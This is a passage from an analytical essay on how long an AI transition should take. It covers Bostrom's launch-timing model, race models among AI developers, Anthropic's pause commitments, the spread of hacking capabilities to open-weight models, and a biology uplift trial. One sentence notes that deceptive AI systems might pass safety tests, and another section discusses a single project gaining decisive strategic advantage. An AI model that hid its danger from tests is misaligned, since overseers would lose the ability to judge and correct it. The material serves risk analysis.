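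The more elaborate version divides time into phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is available, and researchers spend it working on weaker systems. In Phase 2 they have AGI, and the developer can pause before deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

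On these assumptions, the first 16 months of the pause remove almost half of the launch risk. The next five years remove 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, or less than a quarter of it in total. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause lasts 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends when the assumed rate of progress drops.

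The simple rule explains why the pause is short. On Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, waiting is worthwhile if the launch risk is above about 8 percent and falling by 25 percent a year. Once the risk is falling by only 5 percent a year, the threshold rises to about 32 percent. A developer who starts at 20 percent has a risk of about 10 percent after 1.3 years, which is between the two thresholds, so that is the time to launch. The short pause therefore results largely from the assumption that the easy safety gains come early and soon run out. That assumption is plausible, but no one has been able to test it on an AGI.

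Bostrom often finds that developers should also shorten Phase 1 if they can, and he summarizes the overall policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, suppose that AGI would normally take ten years, while launch risk fell from 20 percent at a rate of 5 percent a year. The best plan is to skip all ten years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

He also considers what happens if the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is close, as critics of a long transition describe. He mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and major war, and thinks a sudden change in death rates at that stage would more likely be a rise than a fall. If the death rate doubles at the start of Phase 2, the best pause for an initial risk of 20 percent falls from 1.3 years to less than 7 months. For an initial risk of 80 percent, it falls from 6.3 years to 2.6.

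Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest, even though the danger he assumes is large. An extra 2.5 percent risk of death a year would mean about 200 million additional deaths annually in a world of eight billion people, or a 1 in 40 chance each year that everyone dies. So in his model, a brief pause could still be justified even if the period were very dangerous. If a medical breakthrough instead sharply reduced death rates, it would make sense to wait longer, in some cases for decades.

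The last version adds safety tests. The developer does not know the initial risk and considers seven values, from 1 percent to 99 percent, equally likely. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, a new test gives some evidence about how dangerous the system is, and the developer then either launches or keeps working. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly increases the risk, but people still do better on balance because they avoid some unnecessary waiting.

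The benefit from testing is small in all eight scenarios, at most 3.6 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on them. The model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, which may not be true of the deceptive systems discussed in Section 2.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

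Bostrom's analysis is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. If everybody dies, the loss is the years those people would have lived, and the absence of later generations is not included. Most of the criticism has been about this premise.

Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on Bostrom's paper that even people who exist now want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. In Kulveit's view, the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a social planner decide when to operate. He also expected people to cite the paper to support faster AI development, then fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged.

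Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. On the surgery example, he said that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He agreed that people might well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared.

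Another commenter, habryka, compared the premise to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, habryka argued, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments do give far more weight to their present citizens than to all the people who might ever live. For example, they spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. That denial matters because a voter who gives future generations even a small weight has already rejected the premise.

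One reader rebuilt the basic model to measure how much a small weight on later generations matters. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching in 8 months is best for existing people, who can then expect to live another 1,120 years. If they are willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

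A modest concern for future generations changes the recommendation from hurrying to waiting a decade. But at the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during that wait.

Another reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk represent the expected share of humanity that dies. In the launch-now-or-never model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure concerns only whether life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

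In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The objection about consent applies to any calculation of the best launch date, including one that gives full weight to future generations, because working out what would benefit people does not give anyone permission to impose it on them.

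### Which dangers count

The size of h depends on which of the two ethical views one takes. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, every death counts, and he notes that about 170,000 people die each day. On an "impersonal" view, which also gives weight to everybody who might live in the future, those deaths are still terrible, but they hardly affect how many people will ever live. On this view, existential catastrophe matters most, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

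Bostrom himself took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He now summarizes that paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can, in theory, be best if they reduce existential risk. Decades of delay would lose only a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the initial launch risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year.

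| What counts as a hazard | Hazard per year | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, as in Bostrom's basic model | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Existential catastrophe only, in a dangerous period | 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| Existential catastrophe only, at Binder's illustrative rate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by almost 30 years about when to launch it. Even on the impersonal view, though, delay adds risk. If the existential risk during the wait is 1 percent a year rather than 0.1 percent, the best wait is about a quarter as long.

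The views also rank particular dangers differently. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a disaster on either view, but on the impersonal view it would matter much less than extinction if civilization recovered. Bostrom says in the comments that a war or engineered pandemic could be devastating for existing people even if humanity recovered in the long run. By contrast, permanently losing control to an AI that kept everyone healthy and comfortable might not show up as a loss in a calculation of life expectancy, but on the impersonal view it could be as bad as extinction.

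### Whether the middle of the transition is more dangerous

All of this assumes that the world is in more danger during the transition than afterward. Economists have studied a general version of this idea, in which humanity passes through a "time of perils". In his original paper on growth and existential risk, Aschenbrenner suggested that people may now have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet enough wealth to be willing to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth would increase the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run.

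*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that if a dangerous technology already exists, halting technological development leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. Earlier work often assumed that a society that stopped developing technology would be perfectly safe. The paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

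In the 2024 edition of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell give two reasons why faster growth can reduce total risk. First, the world spends less time at each level of technology. If there are ten dangerous levels, each with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the total risk is about 18 percent when the world spends two years at each level and less than 10 percent when it spends one. Second, growth makes people richer. An extra dollar of consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

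*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula behind this second effect. The hazard rate is m × C<sup>ε</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>, where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people do not hold back for safety, and m, ε and β are constants. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling C doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If people hold back enough output as they grow wealthier, the hazard rises for a time and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

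This partly supports the objection to a long transition. If AI that can help with bioweapons already exists and the defenses do not, a slower transition means more years without them. But the argument about time spent at each level applies only to state risk. If the danger comes from building each new system, going faster removes none of it and leaves less time to learn between systems.

The argument about wealth is weaker when countries are rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The wealth effect also takes time. Governments took years to regulate pollution after people could afford cleaner air, and an AI transition might be over before any similar response. Aschenbrenner also allowed in his original paper that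 eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields less and less.

Danger might also continue after the transition. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an AI-run economy in which the side effects of growth keep increasing. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is dangerous, the AI may do too little about it. A successful launch would then not end the danger, so there would be less reason to hurry toward one.

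For an AI transition, exactly when the dangerous period begins may matter less than how long it lasts and how dangerous each year is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a time of perils that starts on a set date, then tests what happens if it starts immediately unless people pause science. The main conclusions about the value of science change little. This result concerns only the start of the period, and it is about science in general rather than AI.

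Nobody has measured that danger. The AI incidents of 2026 show that capable systems can cause trouble while still far from superintelligence, but we can infer very little about the yearly chance of extinction from hacked companies. In the example of the ten steps, the extra hazard had to reach 0.58 percent a year to cancel the benefit of learning. If the ordinary existential hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the transition would have to make the world almost seven times as dangerous. The main reasons to think it might are racing between developers, the spread of dangerous capabilities and war between rival powers, which the next three sections discuss in turn.

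How much hazard is tolerable depends on how quickly safety work is reducing the launch risk. Suppose the launch risk is 10 percent. If safety work is reducing it by 70 percent a year, as in the first months of Bostrom's Phase 2, waiting longer is worthwhile unless the hazard exceeds about 13 percent a year. That limit drops to about 3 percent if the launch risk is falling by 25 percent a year, and to about 0.6 percent if it is falling by 5 percent a year. A few months of intensive work on a finished system could therefore be worthwhile even if the hazard is very high, but several more years of slow progress would be worthwhile only if it is fairly low.

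## How extra time brings more competitors into the race

In a gradual transition, AI systems far short of superintelligence earn money and prestige for years, whereas in an abrupt takeoff the leader might win before most investors noticed the market. These rewards attract investors to new companies, lead large firms in other businesses to build their own laboratories, and may convince governments that they need a domestic developer. Some newcomers can save years of work by starting from open-weight models, whose spread the next section covers. As more developers enter, the leader's advantage shrinks, and a developer that stops for three months to make a system safer may be overtaken.

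This matters most if making AI safe takes a lot of money or time. Developers want AI that does what they tell it to, and they want to avoid accidents, which bring lawsuits and drive away customers. If safety added 1 percent to the cost of a system, most companies would probably pay. If it added 10 percent, or an extra year of testing, a small laboratory whose founders worried about AI might still accept that, but a large company with several close rivals would need a lot of persuading.

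### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a simple game. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

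Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 4, one team can be ahead of another by up to 4 points in capability, but a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point.

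Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

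s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n).

If the calculated safety level, s, exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. With µ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

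If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a completely hostile rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

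The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. When µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With enmity at 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already only about 5 percent, so the extra teams help only in races that are already fairly safe. Extra teams can also make no difference. If teams don't know any team's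 capability, including their own, and µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, they take full precautions until a ninth team joins.

The results on information surprised the people who built the model. Teams that know nothing are always the safest, because no team learns that it is behind or that a rival is close. But once teams know something, learning more can lower the risk. In the third row of the table, the risk falls from 56 percent when two teams know only their own capabilities to 42 percent when they also know each other's.

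The model does not represent the passage of time. The number of teams is fixed and each chooses its safety level once, so the model cannot show that a longer transition attracts more teams. If it does, then under the model's assumptions it could do harm in three ways. There would be more teams, the gap between the best two would probably be smaller, and the teams would know more about one another because they release products and outsiders publish test scores. A longer transition might also reduce the risk by lowering enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing.

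### Models in which developers choose their speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) holds safety effort fixed and lets each laboratory choose its speed, meaning how much of its computing power it puts into making AI more capable during a takeoff. The takeoff starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Speeding up improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's stake. Each laboratory considers only its own loss when choosing its speed.

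In the main example, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. If the laboratories kept racing but each put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the risk would still be about 54 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

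The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then calculated how much laboratories must care about winning to race that fast. At that speed, an extra month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would explain refusing that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so he attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation helps explain why laboratories might race, but it can't be used to predict how hard they will.

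How much of the extra risk from racing is attributed to the contest between laboratories depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if laboratories already had to count the full hazard they create, removing the contest would close only about another 19 percent of the gap.

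Gan's results mostly support the older model on the effect of adding competitors. Each laboratory races harder as others join if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research spending stays the same. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

The result changes if laboratories share their discoveries. If each one published every advance in capability immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each laboratory's work would also make all of them more capable, so it would bear all the extra hazard from its research. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real laboratories publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

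*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms can hold back more easily when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher or they are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. According to Gan's summary of the model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

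*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race is safest when no team knows how far along anyone is. This is probably because teams in its model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. Firms that deal with each other for years can slow down on condition that the other does too, but they need to see what the other is doing. This favors a long transition, which gives firms more chances to respond to each other.

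Whether a player benefits from restraint also depends on how dangerous the players think racing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates this for a race with invented payoffs. Two players who always develop safely get 59 points each. If one of them switches to unsafe development and avoids disaster, that player gets 121.6, so switching is worthwhile unless the risk of disaster is above about 51.5 percent. If both players are unsafe, each gets 68 when nothing goes wrong, but a player who becomes safe alone gets only 5.4, so neither gains by doing so unless the risk is above about 92 percent. Between those two figures, neither player gains by switching alone, whether both start out safe or unsafe.

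The exact thresholds mean little outside the game, but the pattern is worrying for a transition made in small steps. A developer who looks only at the next step might see a risk of 1 percent, as in the ten-step example in Section 3. That is far too low to make racing look like a mistake, even if the developer would never have accepted the combined risk of all the steps at once.

In some models, self-interest can favor restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies two players who may each have a selfish reason to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It leaves races with more players to future work, but predicts that a moratorium would be rational less often in them. That prediction comes from the 2013 model, so it is not independent evidence that more competitors make a race worse.

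### How long leaders stay ahead

AI models now hold the lead for less time than they used to. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 tests into a capabilities index and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

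These figures exaggerate how often the leading company changed, because a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and the company was ahead for at least 194 days in a row. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 later led for a combined 119 days. Epoch also counts any increase as a new lead, even if it is well within the margin of error.

But the same data also contains evidence that the field is crowded. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on April 23, 2026, with a score of 161.3. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 effectively tied it with 161.0. By the middle of June, six companies besides OpenAI had models that scored higher than GPT-5 had in August 2025: Google, Anthropic and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. In 2023, the few companies at the frontier were all Western. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models are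 still behind, and that since 2023 they have lagged by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

This evidence fits the claim that time brings in competitors, but doesn't prove it. Epoch's record covers only one history, and GPT-4's long lead may have been a fluke. The record also doesn't measure how much anybody skimped on safety. It does show that a leader can lose first place after a short delay. In Gan's example, a laboratory that halves its research share throughout the takeoff finishes about four months late. Since 2024, first place has usually changed hands at least twice in that much time.

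### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 for much the same reason. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised, whether or not other developers did the same, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic warns in it that if one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

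An appendix now sets out two cases in which Anthropic promises to delay. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. (The policy's working definition of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.) Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make a strong argument of this kind, and Anthropic needs time to match them.

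Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation that critics of a long transition fear most. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead closely resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If leads last only weeks, the leader has little time for precautions.

The revision weakens Anthropic's commitments less than it seems to. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company a reason not to admit it. A strict promise does little good if the company that made it also decides when it applies and has a strong incentive to say it doesn't.

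Anthropic can also pause when it has not promised to. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In August it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. So the policy is good evidence that competition changes what a developer is willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what a developer will do after a serious scare.

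### Is first place worth less in a slow takeoff?

Defenders of a slow takeoff can argue that even if it attracts more competitors, the race doesn't get worse, because competitors take fewer risks when losing is less damaging. In Cotra's example of a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could be decisive, so rivals have reason to risk almost anything to close it. In a slow takeoff, the runner-up can still have a good business. Similarly, in Gan's model, if laboratories care as much about winning as in his main example but the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, they race even faster.

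A slow takeoff also leaves time to agree on rules. This is important because restraint by one developer achieves little. When a single laboratory in Gan's model adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. A rule that bound all of them would work much better, but governments and companies are unlikely to negotiate one in a few weeks. (A later section considers proposals to limit the number of developers instead.)

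Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the claim that first place would be worth less. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years were, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months should be enough. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30 percent or more.

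A project could get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Other developers could form a coalition against the leader and share their AI research, but he thought this would be harder to organize than a trade embargo.

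If he was right, a slow takeoff could have many competitors racing for a prize that only one can win. But he later found a serious mistake. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage), he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival acquires 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If shared progress then makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival can acquire those 100 ideas in about five weeks.

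A leader can keep its lead in time only if it produces much of the progress itself. If 90 percent of its new ideas come from public research, its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that the lead in ideas might matter most after all, and he agreed that this was possible. The record since 2023 is ambiguous. No single model since GPT-4 has led for as long as four months, but OpenAI as a company has, and a laboratory's best unreleased system may be further ahead than its public ones.

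Under the race model, the two sides need to settle whether a slow takeoff reduces enmity, or how much losing matters, by a larger factor than it increases the number of teams. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so going from two teams to five leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls from 1 to 0.4. When teams know everything, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so halving the lead leaves safety unchanged if enmity also halves.

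Falling behind does not hurt a developer very much now. OpenAI and Anthropic both do a large business, although neither can stay ahead for long. But developers also act on how they expect the race to end. In Gan's example, progress speeds up so much that the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last 3 of the 18 months. If developers expect a finish like that, with the winner taking nearly everything, they have reason to race from the beginning, and the slow years before the finish mainly give more developers time to join.

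## How dangerous capabilities spread while the transition lasts

Groups that aren't competing to build the most capable AI can still get the capabilities the leaders had a few months earlier. By the middle of 2026, anybody could download a model about as good at certain hacking tasks as the best models of the previous February. Critics of a slow transition fear that such capabilities will reach criminals, terrorists and hostile governments before the rest of society has learned to protect itself.

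### The exposure window

A dangerous capability first appears in the model of a leading developer, which can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. After a lag, many other people can get the same capability without supervision. Defenders also need time, for example to fix the software flaws the AI can find. The exposure window is the period when the capability is widely available but the defenses are not ready. If L is the lag and D is the time defenders need, both measured from the capability's first appearance, the window lasts D − L. If D is smaller than L, there is no window.

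For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that did about as well on short hacking tasks. Suppose defenders need 12 months from the release of Opus 4.6 to protect most systems against attacks of that quality. Nobody knows the real figure. The window then runs from June 2026 to February 2027, or eight months. The table shows how a three-month delay at different points would change it.

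| Three-month delay to | Widely available | Defenses ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | June 2026 | February 2027 | 8 months |
| The spread | September 2026 | February 2027 | 5 months |
| The defenses | June 2026 | May 2027 | 11 months |
| The frontier, if others copy it | September 2026 | May 2027 | 8 months |
| The frontier, if others get there by themselves | June 2026 | May 2027 | 11 months |
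| The frontier, if others copy it but defenders still start in February | September 2026 | February 2027 | 5 months |

If companies like Z.ai advance mainly by copying the leaders, a delay at the frontier postpones the window without shortening it. If they would have reached the same point anyway, the delay lengthens the window, because defenders get one month of warning instead of four. A slower frontier shortens the window only if defenders prepare for a capability before anyone has it.

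The danger also depends on how many people hold the capability. Suppose no malicious people have it when the window opens, and g more get it each month. Over a window of W months, they have it for a combined ½ × g × W² person-months, which is 12.5g for a five-month window, 32g for eight months and 60.5g for 11. Cutting the window from eight months to five therefore removes about 61 percent of the opportunity for attacks, while extending it to 11 nearly doubles that opportunity.

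### How capabilities get out

Anyone who waits can train the same model for less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. About every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to recognize images with a given accuracy. Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a given result by about 72 percent a year.

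Actual prices have fallen at about that rate. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 73 percent a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 68 percent a year. These figures are old and cover the cost of training models, not using them.

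In the paper's notation, a developer that spends i dollars gets performance p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)), where f<sub>h</sub> converts money into computation and f<sub>a</sub> converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and his coauthors call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can build for $50 million what used to cost $100 million, and a company with $1 billion can build what would have cost $2 billion.

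The richest developers therefore tend to stay ahead and discover new dangerous capabilities first, even as older ones spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing the few developers that spend the most. Where performance has a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up completely, but attackers can do harm without catching up. A model good enough to break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous no matter how much better the leader's model is, unless somebody uses the better model to protect the hospital.

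Open-weight release lets people use a model without paying to train it. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, and the developer can never take the weights back. Other developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Thieves might steal the weights of an unreleased model, which could shrink the lag between the developer and whoever has the stolen copy to almost nothing.

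The cost of using a capability can fall even faster than the cost of training it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, or 60 percent less. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents five months later, or 98 percent less. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and real costs may differ.

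### How long the lag is now

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, on its index of general capability. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months if they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

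The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models may be larger than public tests suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on improving public scores. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Holding these models back gives defenders more warning only if the companies tell them what the models can do.

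AISI's July 2026 estimate of the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main simulation, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

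The trend in these numbers is unclear. AISI's estimate of the lag has shrunk, but Epoch's has grown slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that by October, GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for hacking, was six to seven months behind.

A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had observed, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match them. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model best at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it too was far behind the leading American models in a joint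 test by the British and American institutes. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain the gap. Perhaps a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss.

The date when a capability first runs on a home computer may be the important one for an attacker who wants to avoid notice. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of earlier frontier models within a year. Once a capability runs on home computers, nobody can limit it by watching large data centers.

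### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

A model that knows a lot of biology may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

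The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial did not find that AI helps novices finish this kind of work, but it is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

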